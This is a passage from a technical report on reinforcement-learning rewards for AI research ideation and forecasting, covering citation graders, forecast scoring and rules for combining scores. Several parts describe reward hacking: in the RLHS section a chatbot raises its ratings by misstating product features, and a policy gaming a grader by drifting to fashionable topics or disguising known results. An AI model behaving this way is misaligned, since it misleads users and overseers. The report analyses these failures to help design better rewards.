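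Developers can also spend money on improving ideas before carrying them out. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a model write 16 ideas on each of ten topics and compared ways of choosing which to develop. Ranking the raw ideas produced none that met the standard for a strong proposal. Developing four per topic, chosen partly for variety, produced an average of 23.7 strong and distinct proposals, compared with 22.2 when the four were chosen at random. The small difference suggests that developing the ideas mattered more than how they were chosen. But the same small model wrote, developed and judged the ideas, and nobody carried any of them out, so the higher scores may reflect more detailed proposals rather than better research.

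A search for a single success can stop at the first idea that works, but training with GRPO requires scores for bad ideas as well as good ones. If developers run only the top-ranked ideas, they will never find out which good ones the grader ranked low.

The developer can avoid this by testing the ranking before relying on it. In the example, they could run 100 randomly chosen ideas for $10,000 and correlate the cheap scores with the measured results. A sample of that size would usually be enough to detect a true correlation of 0.3. If the ranking works as well as the example assumes, it saves almost $1,900 per success, so six successes would cover the cost of the test.

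## Learn from citations, later papers and resolved forecasts

To find out whether a new idea works, a developer has to pay someone to carry it out. For published work, someone has already paid for this, and other researchers have reacted to the result. Their reactions, such as citations, cost little to collect, but as a training signal they are affected by factors other than quality and arrive late. A paper may need years to gather its citations, while developers now replace their models within months.

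### What else makes people cite a paper

Better papers tend to attract more citations, but so do papers on growing topics, by famous authors or in prominent journals, and papers that happen to catch readers' attention. The citation count alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

A paper's topic affects its citation count because citations come from later papers, and in a fast-growing topic, later papers outnumber the earlier ones they could cite.

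The effect of fame on citations is harder to isolate, because famous scientists may also write better papers. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) examines papers that scientists published before winning a prestigious medical research appointment. The appointment couldn't have changed the papers' content, yet afterwards their citations rose compared with a matched sample. The rise was small and short-lived, but larger for papers of uncertain quality.

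Luck in timing can have a larger effect. The National Bureau of Economic Research emails economists a weekly list of new papers in an effectively random order. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found in *It's Good to Be First* that being first on the list made readers about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite a paper.

*The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) studies how a journal affects citations through a natural experiment: some papers have been published twice, in different journals. Because the text is the same, it can't explain a difference in citations between the copies. The journal's effect is hard to correct for in other ways because good papers get into better journals. Comparing only papers from the same journal would remove the journal's effect, but also part of the difference in quality that a developer wants to measure.

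Citations also agree poorly with expert judgement of strong papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among papers accepted at the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference, although the two did correlate among 680 rejected papers. The scores, the citations or both could be poor measures of quality.

Whether a cause of citations is visible in the text matters a great deal for training. A grader that reads only titles and abstracts has no information about where a paper was listed in an email, so that kind of luck mostly adds noise to its training labels. But the grader can identify a paper's topic from the text and learn that fashionable topics predict citations. A policy trained against that grader can then choose fashionable topics.

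### How a weaker paper wins

Suppose a biologist publishes the dam explanation from the invented lake case. In the same month, someone else publishes a weaker paper on fish and heatwaves, a subject that ten times as many people study.

| | Heatwave paper | Dam paper |
|---|---|---|
| Later papers on the topic | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share of them that cite this paper | 2% | 10% |
| Citations | 40 | 20 |
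| Citations of an average paper on the topic | 60 | 10 |
| Citations compared with that average | 0.67 times | 2 times |

The heatwave paper has twice as many citations as the dam paper, although it is below average for its topic and the dam paper is far above average for its own. A grader trained on this pair learns to prefer the heatwave paper. Dividing each paper's citations by its topic's average would reverse the order, provided someone can draw the boundaries of the topics. If the developer counted both papers under "freshwater biology", both counts would be divided by the same average and the heatwave paper would rank higher again.

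### A grader trained on old papers

Developers can avoid waiting for citations by training a grader on old papers whose citation counts are already known. The grader learns to predict from the text which of two papers was cited more, and can then score new ideas immediately. However, the policy's reward is then a prediction of future citations, based on what an earlier research community liked.

Tong and colleagues built such a grader from their 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by subject label and date. The two papers in a pair differ by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. The invented pair above would qualify if both papers had the same label. About 83% of the pairs are from physics.

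The grader reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. GRPO trains it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In tests, the grader judges each pair in both orders and must be right both times, so random guessing would score 25% and always choosing the first paper would score 0%. The best grader started from Qwen3-30B.

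| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online and in the news | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The model can't have got the result in the third row by reading about the famous papers during pretraining, because its developer released it in July 2025, before any of those papers came out. The transfer to biology is much weaker, which suggests that some of what the grader learned is specific to particular fields.

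The main test is easier than the training data, because the papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on it without this training, so a strong general model already predicts citations about as well as the trained grader. Tong and colleagues counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were 7 to 19 months old. The test on those papers shows that the grader can predict early popularity, which may differ from lasting influence.

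### Rewarding ideas by their win rate

The team then used a smaller version of the grader, which was 77.3% accurate, to train a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It does this eight times, and the grader compares all 28 pairs of ideas.

reward = comparisons won ÷ (ideas in the group − 1)

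When each of eight ideas is compared with the other seven, an idea's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, so five wins earn 0.71. Comparing ideas is easier than scoring each one out of ten, and every group provides some signal because 28 wins can't divide equally among eight ideas. However, the average reward in a group is always 0.5, so developers can't use it to tell whether the ideas are improving or getting worse. Even if all eight ideas are worthless, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage.

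Tong and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which of two ideas would collect more citations, and took the majority verdict. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy beat its untrained version on 81.5% of the test papers and 83.0% of papers from after the training period. A policy trained with rewards from a grader that had no citation training still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the comparisons, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a language model's existing predictions of what would be cited, and the citation data added 8.5 to 12.5 points.

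The trained policy's ideas also won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas by GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those three models were again the judges, so each helped judge its own ideas.

The three models are a reasonable choice for predicting citations, since their majority verdict was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But the abstracts of real papers report what happened, whereas nobody carried out the proposed ideas, so their abstracts could claim any result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang also found that experts' scores before and after execution were almost unrelated. The models' verdict on a proposed abstract is therefore weak evidence that the idea would work, and only slightly better evidence that a paper about it would be popular.

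### What matching removes

Matching the pairs removes the largest differences between fields and between dates. Other confounders remain in the training labels, but Tong and colleagues tested the trained grader on two sets of pairs with tighter controls.

| Confounder | In the training pairs | In the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Field and date | matched | matched |
| Authors and institution | free to differ | 541 pairs linked to the same computer scientist |
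| Topic within a field | free to differ | 245 pairs with similar abstracts |
| Journal or conference | free to differ | no test |
| Publicity and luck | free to differ | no test |

Training raised both graders' accuracy by 8 to 12 points in both tests. For the larger grader, this was close to its gain on the main test. The graders must therefore have learned something besides who wrote a paper and its broad topic. But a grader can judge well between papers on the same topic and still favour the more fashionable topic when the topics differ. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the grader correctly picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that interest in such algorithms will last longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it has little to do with which paper is better.

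The policy's set-up limits this problem somewhat, because all eight ideas in a group follow up the same paper and so often share a topic. But the instructions allow the policy to move to another task or field, and an idea that moved to a more popular one would tend to win. Developers could check for this by sorting the policy's ideas by topic at intervals during training and comparing each topic's share with its share at the start.

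### Novel papers have to wait

Early citations have another fault that matching by date can't fix. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied research articles published in 2001 across all sciences. They counted an article as novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of the articles made any new combination. Wang and colleagues classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

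In a 2016 summary, the three reported on more than a million articles and 14 years of citations. Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of ending up among the most cited 1% of their field. They were less likely than other articles to be in that group during the first three years, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. Novel articles also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, and became highly cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own.

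A grader trained on citations from the first two or three years after publication can learn to give novel work lower scores, much as the evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' study of medical proposals seem to have done. Tong and colleagues trained on papers from as late as 2024, which had at most about two years to collect citations. They mention papers that gain citations slowly among the limitations of their method.

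Waiting for 14 years of citations would mean training a grader on papers written around 2012, when machine learning researchers were interested in quite different questions. Novelty would still not reliably predict success. Odds 40% above a base rate of 1% come to about 1.4%, so very few highly novel articles become hits. A new combination of journals is also only a rough sign of a new idea.

### Matching ideas to later papers

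A citation-trained grader predicts how well an idea will do. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) instead checks whether other researchers later had the same idea and how well their papers did. It gives a model only the literature from before a cutoff date, then compares the model's ideas with papers published afterwards.

1. A program turns each idea and each later paper into an embedding and finds the 20 papers closest to each idea.
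2. A paper counts as a match if its cosine similarity to the idea is at least 0.96.
3. Each matching paper gets an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations, scaled from 0 to 1 + 0.4 × (1 for a top conference, otherwise 0)

4. The idea receives the highest impact among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

Jiang set the cutoff at June 2023 and collected 27,589 papers on ten AI topics from the following 30 months. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 ideas after searching the earlier literature and 100 after seeing only the name of a topic. The search-based ideas averaged 0.297 on HINDSIGHT, and the others averaged 0.119. Qwen3-32B graded the two groups almost equally, with overall scores of 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the search-based ideas, those that Qwen3-32B rated more novel tended to score lower on HINDSIGHT, with a correlation of −0.29.

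The formula gives conferences more influence than the weights suggest. It scales citations against the most cited paper in the collection, so nearly all papers score close to zero on citations. A paper from outside the seven listed conferences would need about two thirds of the top paper's citations to outscore an uncited paper from one of them. The median score of the search-based ideas was 0.403, which is what an idea gets for matching a conference paper that has hardly any citations relative to the top paper.

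Most of the gap between the two groups arises because 81% of the search-based ideas matched something, compared with 42% of the others. Among ideas with a match, the averages were much closer, at about 0.37 and 0.28. The gap also depends on the similarity threshold. Nearly all texts about AI have similarities between 0.91 and 0.98 in this system, and raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.965 increased the ratio between the groups from 1.1 to 3.8. The search-based ideas scored higher throughout that range, but "2.5 times better" is partly a result of choosing 0.96.

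A more serious problem is that the model may have been trained on some of the later papers used to score its ideas. Its knowledge runs to December 2023, six months past the study's cutoff, so papers from those months could have leaked into its ideas. Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin against leakage, but a safety margin would require the model's knowledge to end before the cutoff. The study's best example of a successful idea matched the IP-Adapter paper, which has 1,397 citations and describes a method for controlling image generators. It came out in August 2023, within those six months. Leakage doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two groups of ideas, since the same model produced both, though papers from early 2023 might have led it to recall their sequels. Scoring the ideas only against papers from 2024 onwards would remove most of the doubt.

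Jiang concludes from the negative correlation with novelty that graders overrate ideas that merely sound novel. This is plausible because novelty graders are unstable, and some of the ideas that the grader rated highly but that scored zero on HINDSIGHT were grand and vague. But the way HINDSIGHT scores ideas could also explain the correlation. An idea far from anything other people were about to do would deserve a high novelty rating and would also match no later paper, so even a perfect novelty grader's ratings might correlate negatively with the score.

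Jiang accepts that the method has a conformity bias. That bias may be tolerable when evaluating existing systems, but using the method as a reward would train the policy to propose what many others are about to publish, because a crowded topic offers more papers to match and more chances that one of them appeared at a top conference. The explanation of the dam would score zero if nobody else thought of it within 30 months.

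Experimental results avoid part of this problem, since they don't depend on fame or on how many people work on a topic. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to read a research goal and two ideas, then predict which idea did better when tested. In early runs that used only reinforcement learning, the model got reward without proper reasoning and left its arguments incomplete. The fix was to train it first on a small set of worked examples. The labels still cover only ideas that someone chose to test.

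### Rewarding forecasts

A forecast about a public event has a cleaner outcome than a paper does. Whether a parliament confirms a certain prime minister doesn't depend on who made the forecast or how well they wrote it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a given date and stated a probability p. Once the event had resolved, its reward was the negative of the Brier score:

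reward = −(p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the error is squared, forecasters minimize their average loss by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who answers 70% loses 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 for answering 90% and 0.30 for answering 100%.

A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, and considers rubrics as an additional reward for good research. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a reward based on a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened. Luck averages out over many questions, so the practical problem is finding enough questions.

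### Finding enough questions

Waiting for forecasts to resolve takes too long, and past events are useful only if the model hasn't already learned their outcomes. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question once, in date order. When they repeated questions, it memorised the outcomes. They also dropped test questions if another model detected that the headlines contained information from after the question's date.

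In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made forecasting questions from old news. One model wrote up to three questions about each of 248,321 articles, and another removed those that were unclear or gave away the answer. This left 52,183 questions, or 7%. When they did not remove leaked answers, the model they trained became worse at forecasting.

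Chandak and colleagues use questions whose answer is a name or a place, because a model with faulty reasoning is right half the time on yes-or-no questions. The model gives an answer and its probability q of being right. The Brier part of the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If q matches the model's actual chance of being right, the expected reward is q². On a hard question, better research that doubled this chance from 5% to 10% would raise the expected reward by less than 0.01, which gives the model little incentive to improve. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a reward for accuracy, which raises the gain by another 0.05. Rewarding accuracy alone made the stated probabilities less reliable.

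A model can learn more from each question by answering it on several dates. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way. On each date the model searched the news available by then, and all its forecasts were scored against the final outcome. Every event came after the release of the model, GLM-4.5-Air, so it could not have memorised the results. After training, its Brier score on new events from March to May 2026 fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Training on one date per event lowered the Brier score only to 0.668. These scores add up the errors for all possible outcomes, so they aren't comparable with Turtel and colleagues' figures.

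### A flaw in the usual training step

Ordinary GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group, and all three teams dropped this step. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half of the policy's forecasts are 70% and half are 90%. If the event happens, the forecasts lose 0.09 and 0.01, which have a standard deviation of 0.04. If it doesn't, they lose 0.49 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The division therefore shrinks the lesson of a surprise four times as much as the lesson of an expected result. By Ye and colleagues' formula for large groups, it pushes the policy towards a forecast of

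(0.8 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 0.04 + 0.2 ÷ 0.16) = 94%

instead of 80%. Turtel and colleagues saw the same overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. The model trained without it had a different fault and sometimes lapsed into gibberish or a mixture of Chinese and English, which the researchers reduced with penalties.

### What forecasters learn

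The training made forecasts more accurate, but not as accurate as market prices. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from Turtel and colleagues' best model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 model from 2024, and 0.151 for Polymarket prices. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training improved the Brier score of a model with 32 billion parameters by 27% and halved the error in its stated probabilities.

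Ye and colleagues also tested what the model had learned by giving several readers, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the articles found by the trained and untrained models. The readers' scores were only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, and it kept a lead of 0.035 when neither had any articles. More than half of its advantage as a reader may therefore come from general habits, such as avoiding extreme probabilities, rather than from a better understanding of the evidence.

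This limits what forecasts can do for research. In the lake case, a developer could use each explanation to estimate the probability that fish will die next July if the county opens the dam's gates in April. The dam explanation implies a low probability and the heatwave explanation doesn't, so the outcome would favour one over the other. But a forecaster who knew only how often fish die in similar lakes might score nearly as well without explaining the deaths. To reward an explanation, the developer needs questions for which the rival explanations imply different probabilities, and those are much harder to produce in large numbers than questions about the news.

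### Judging after simulated consequences

If the real outcome is too far away, a rater can judge a simulated one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the observation that a rater who scores advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. A chatbot can raise its score by making the customer too optimistic. Their remedy is to show raters a plausible outcome before they score:

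1. A customer who needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A second model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The rater compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out.

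During training, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the rater and the simulator. After training, 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings made with hindsight. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Utility was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest was $400 scored 0.8.

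| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave better advice. In one example, one chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

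Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even if the simulator makes mistakes. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by distorting the facts. This removes the reward for persuasion, but a policy can still learn to produce answers that fit the simulator's mistakes. That hardly matters in a shop, where the list of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. It matters more in research, where nobody yet knows the consequences. A simulator based on the textbook account of the lake would predict that the fish die again in the next hot July whatever the county does with the dam, and raters who saw that prediction would reward the heatwave explanation every time. Before using a simulator in this way, a developer could have it predict the results of experiments that finished after its training cutoff, and score those predictions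 like any other forecasts.

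## Combine the scores into a reward and train on it

Checkers, graders, experiments and forecasts produce scores, but GRPO needs one number for each output. Developers must decide which scores to use, how to combine them, and whether to reward the policy for its average output or its best one. These choices affect which outputs training makes more probable, even when every score is accurate.

### Which scores to include

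Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train for several qualities at once. In *Learning to Generate Research Idea with Dynamic Control*, they built separate reward models for the novelty, feasibility and effectiveness of research ideas. Their policy, based on Llama 2, had a control for each quality that they could turn up while it wrote. When they raised the novelty control from 1 to 4, the average novelty score rose from 6.4 to 7.3 out of 10 while feasibility fell from 6.1 to 4.9, a trade-off that a single overall score would have hidden.

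The scores came from GPT-4. The paper reports a correlation of 0.995 between GPT-4's novelty scores and those of experts, but this was calculated from the average scores of just three models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 and the experts agree about individual ideas. GRPO depends on that agreement because it compares individual ideas within a group.

Developers can also reward a model for how much it improves an idea. In *DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy drafts an idea, gets comments from one model and revises the draft. Another model, which can see the idea from a real paper, scores both versions, and the reward is the difference between the scores. Fan and colleagues keep the two models separate so that the policy can't raise its reward by echoing the comments.

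If the scores are consistent, the improvements counted by this reward add up to the last score minus the first. Three drafts that score 2, 5 and 7 earn 5, while three that score 7, 8 and 9 earn only 2. A policy could earn more by starting with a bad draft, unless the developer also rewards the quality of the final one.

### Three rules with three different winners

Suppose a group contains three ideas, each scored from 0 to 1 on correctness and novelty. The developer could add each idea's two scores, multiply them, or use a gate that rewards novelty only if correctness is at least 0.8.

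| Idea | Correctness | Novelty | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | **0.1** |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | **0.30** | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 0.20 | 0 |

Under the sum, C wins although it is probably wrong, because its novelty makes up for its low correctness. This trade-off is acceptable for brainstorming, where people will check every idea anyway, or for qualities that can partly replace each other. Changing the weights would not make B win. A wins if correctness counts more than about 1.29 times as much as novelty, and otherwise C does. Weighted sums tend to favour extremes over balanced ideas like B.

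Multiplying the scores makes most sense if correctness is the probability that an idea is right and novelty is its value if right, because the product is then the idea's expected value. Both scores need a true zero, so a novelty rating from 1 to 5 would need rescaling first.

A gate is the safest choice when a program can check correctness, or when a wrong result would do harm. But it treats correctness scores of 0.79 and 0.2 alike, and if no idea passes, the policy learns nothing from the group. Standardising the rewards can also exaggerate the value of a dull idea. Idea A gets a reward of only 0.1, but because the others get 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.41, which trains the policy to restate what is already known.

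There is little direct evidence on which rule for combining scores trains the best policy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared adding the scores with multiplying them when training Llama 3.1 8B to write answers that were both good and different from one another. The model trained on the product won 55.2% of comparisons on one general benchmark, and the model trained on the sum won 53.2%. On creative writing, the sum was slightly ahead, at 69.2% to 68.8%. Adding required standardising both scores first, because otherwise the score with the wider range could dominate. Neither score measured correctness, so the experiment doesn't settle which rule is best for research ideas.

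### When the novelty score is wrong

Suppose A restates a known result in invented terms, which raises its novelty score from 0.1 to 0.4, as in the earlier text-distance example. Its sum becomes 1.3, its product 0.36 and its gated reward 0.4, so A now wins under all three rules.

If the grader instead overrates C's novelty, the effect depends on the rule. Suppose C's true novelty is 0.7. Its sum should then be 0.9, so the error makes C win under the sum when B should have. Under the product, B wins either way, and the gate excludes C whatever its novelty.

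An error in the novelty score changes the sum by the full error and the product by the error times the correctness score. It changes the gated reward by the full error if the idea passes the gate and not at all if it fails. The product and the gate therefore limit the damage when the novelty of a probably wrong idea is overrated, but they give little protection when an unoriginal but correct idea is scored as new.

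The gate also depends heavily on the correctness score. If a checker wrongly accepts C, C earns 1.0, ten times as much as A.

Small random errors can matter too, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. If every idea in a group is equally good and noise moves the scores by about 0.01, the division produces advantages of about 1 in size. When Li, Zhang and colleagues left out the division, the win rate of ordinary GRPO rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on the general benchmark. On mathematics, where the rewards were either 0 or 1, leaving it out made little difference.

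### Why average reward discourages discovery

Suppose a safe policy always produces ideas worth 1, while a risky policy produces an idea worth 5 a tenth of the time and otherwise one worth nothing. The risky policy's average is 0.5, so training for average reward favours the safe one. But if each policy makes 20 attempts and a developer keeps only the best, the safe policy still gets 1 and the risky policy can expect

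5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 4.4

The risky policy is already ahead with three attempts, when its expected best is 1.36.

The same preference for safety arises within a GRPO group. Suppose ten safe ideas each receive a reward of 1, one risky idea succeeds and receives 5, and nine risky ideas fail and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.75, so each safe idea is 0.25 above it, the successful risky idea is 4.25 above it, and each failure is 0.75 below it. The risky ideas' differences from the mean add up to −2.5, so training reinforces the one success but makes risky ideas less probable overall. This may help explain why Si, Yang and colleagues' training on execution results raised the average reward without clearly improving the best idea.

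### Training for the best of several attempts

One alternative is to reward the policy for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A small increase in p raises pass@k by k × (1 − p)^(k − 1) times that amount. As *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains, the factor (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. With k = 8, the multiplier is 0.06 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 5.6 for one it solves once in 20 attempts. An average-reward objective would give both problems a multiplier of 1, so training for pass@8 gives hard problems much more weight.

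In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) derive a reward for training a model to get at least one of k attempts right. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and k is 4. Each correct attempt earns 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, and each wrong attempt earns 0.5 times the chance that three attempts chosen at random from the other seven include a correct one.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Reward for a right attempt | Reward for a wrong attempt | Difference |
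|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 5 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A wrong attempt reduces the reward only slightly when a right one is likely to accompany it, so the policy can try something unusual. Once five of the eight attempts are right, any four of the eight must include a right one, and training shifts to other problems.

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on competition mathematics with k = 1 and with k = 8. The higher k raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered its success rate on a single attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. The researchers report that changing k gradually during training can improve both measures.

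Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the right attempt. Unit tests or a proof assistant make this easy. If an expert has to read 16 research proposals to find the good one, a small loss in each proposal's quality may outweigh the gain in pass@k.

### Searching for one excellent result

Many discoveries are better measured by a continuous score, such as a program's running time, than by success or failure. In a search for such a discovery, only the best solution matters. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) describe the objective behind TTT-Discover, the method that produced the fast AlphaFold program mentioned earlier, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They point out that with average reward, cutting a running time from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds hardly changes the reward, although it may require a breakthrough.

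Their objective gives exponentially more weight to higher rewards. In the form given by *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), it is

objective = (1 ÷ β) × log(average of e^(β × reward))

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the highest possible reward. For the safe and risky policies above, it gives these values:

| β | Safe policy | Risky policy |
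|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.85 |

A large β makes early training unstable, while a small one leaves almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore choose β separately for each group, so that the weights always differ from equal weights by a fixed amount. This is how much they would differ if half the group shared all the weight equally.

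The method also reuses earlier solutions as starting points. The researchers tested the method on the AlphaFold program with one part removed at a time. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Method | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Fixed β | 1,484 |
| Average reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse without training | 2,061 |
| Training without reuse | 5,274 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 5,352 |

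With reuse, training on the average barely improved on no training, and the new objective accounted for most of the remaining gain. Without reuse, the new objective produced almost no gain. The table covers only one problem, and further tuning might have helped some of the weaker versions. But the method also set records on other problems, including a tighter bound on a problem that Erdős posed in 1955. A typical run cost about $500.

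In all these tasks, a correctness gate gives zero to any solution that fails its validity checks. The gate matters more under this objective than it would if training maximized the average score, because exponential weights magnify scoring errors. With β = 1, overrating an idea by three points multiplies its weight by about 20. Even a valid score can fail to measure the real goal. For an application that removed noise from measurements of gene activity, an outside reviewer, Eric Sun, cautioned that higher benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights.

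Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit the method to continuous rewards and leave pass-or-fail rewards and uncheckable problems to future work. Concentrating on high rewards can also stop the model from exploring directions that score poorly at first. *CURIO* (2026) tries to counter this by adding a curiosity bonus to the task reward.

### Rare correct answers that training loses

A policy can stop producing some good answers even when every reward is right. GRPO reinforces only answers sampled in the group, and because probabilities must add up to one, making those answers more likely can make other correct answers less likely.

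Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update carries this risk. Let μ be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that it is correct in some rare way, and N the group size. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts, but none of the rare correct ones, is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

If half of all attempts are right and one in 20 is right in the rare way, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts but no rare right one is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. The danger is therefore greatest at 8, which is a common group size. Small groups often contain only right or only wrong attempts, so training on them changes nothing, while large groups usually include the rare answer.

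Their remedy is to multiply every advantage in a group by

weight = (1 − share of attempts that are right)^γ

With γ = 0.5, a group with one right attempt in eight keeps 94% of its usual weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. The policy then learns less from problems it already solves. Training Qwen2.5-7B gave these averages on six mathematics tests:

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
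|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO matched the breadth of GRPO run with groups four times as large, but the untrained model already solved as many problems in 256 attempts, so F-GRPO mainly prevented a loss of breadth. Much of its benefit on these tests may come from making smaller updates. GRPO reached 69.2% with a lower learning rate chosen to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates. On tests from other subjects, the lower learning rate helped much less. GRPO scored 57.9% with it and 55.9% without it, compared with 63.3% for F-GRPO.

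### Rewarding unusual solutions

F-GRPO gives the same weight to every attempt in a group, whether its method is common or rare. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, distinguish between them. A larger model sorts the attempts by overall strategy, ignoring wording and small steps. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, for example, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong together, while one that factors the expression is different. The new advantage is

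advantage = GRPO advantage ÷ (number of attempts with the same strategy)^α

Suppose six of eight attempts are right, five by the formula and one by factoring. Each right attempt has a GRPO advantage of 0.58. With α = 1, the factoring solution keeps 0.58 and each formula solution gets 0.58/5 ≈ 0.12, so the two strategies receive equal total weight. The same division applies to wrong attempts, so a common mistake gets a smaller penalty per attempt than a rare one.

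On a high-school mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B trained with this method had a pass rate of 0.160, averaged over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts, compared with 0.116 for ordinary GRPO. The researchers also compared the trained model's correct solutions with published human methods for 20 hard problems. In 32 attempts per problem, the trained model covered more of these methods than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the untrained model found two.

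These results show greater variety, but not new mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward measures rarity only among the attempts at one problem. A textbook method therefore counts as rare if the policy seldom uses it on that problem.

Li, Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea for writing and conversation in their method, called DARLING. A trained classifier judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and then

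reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ

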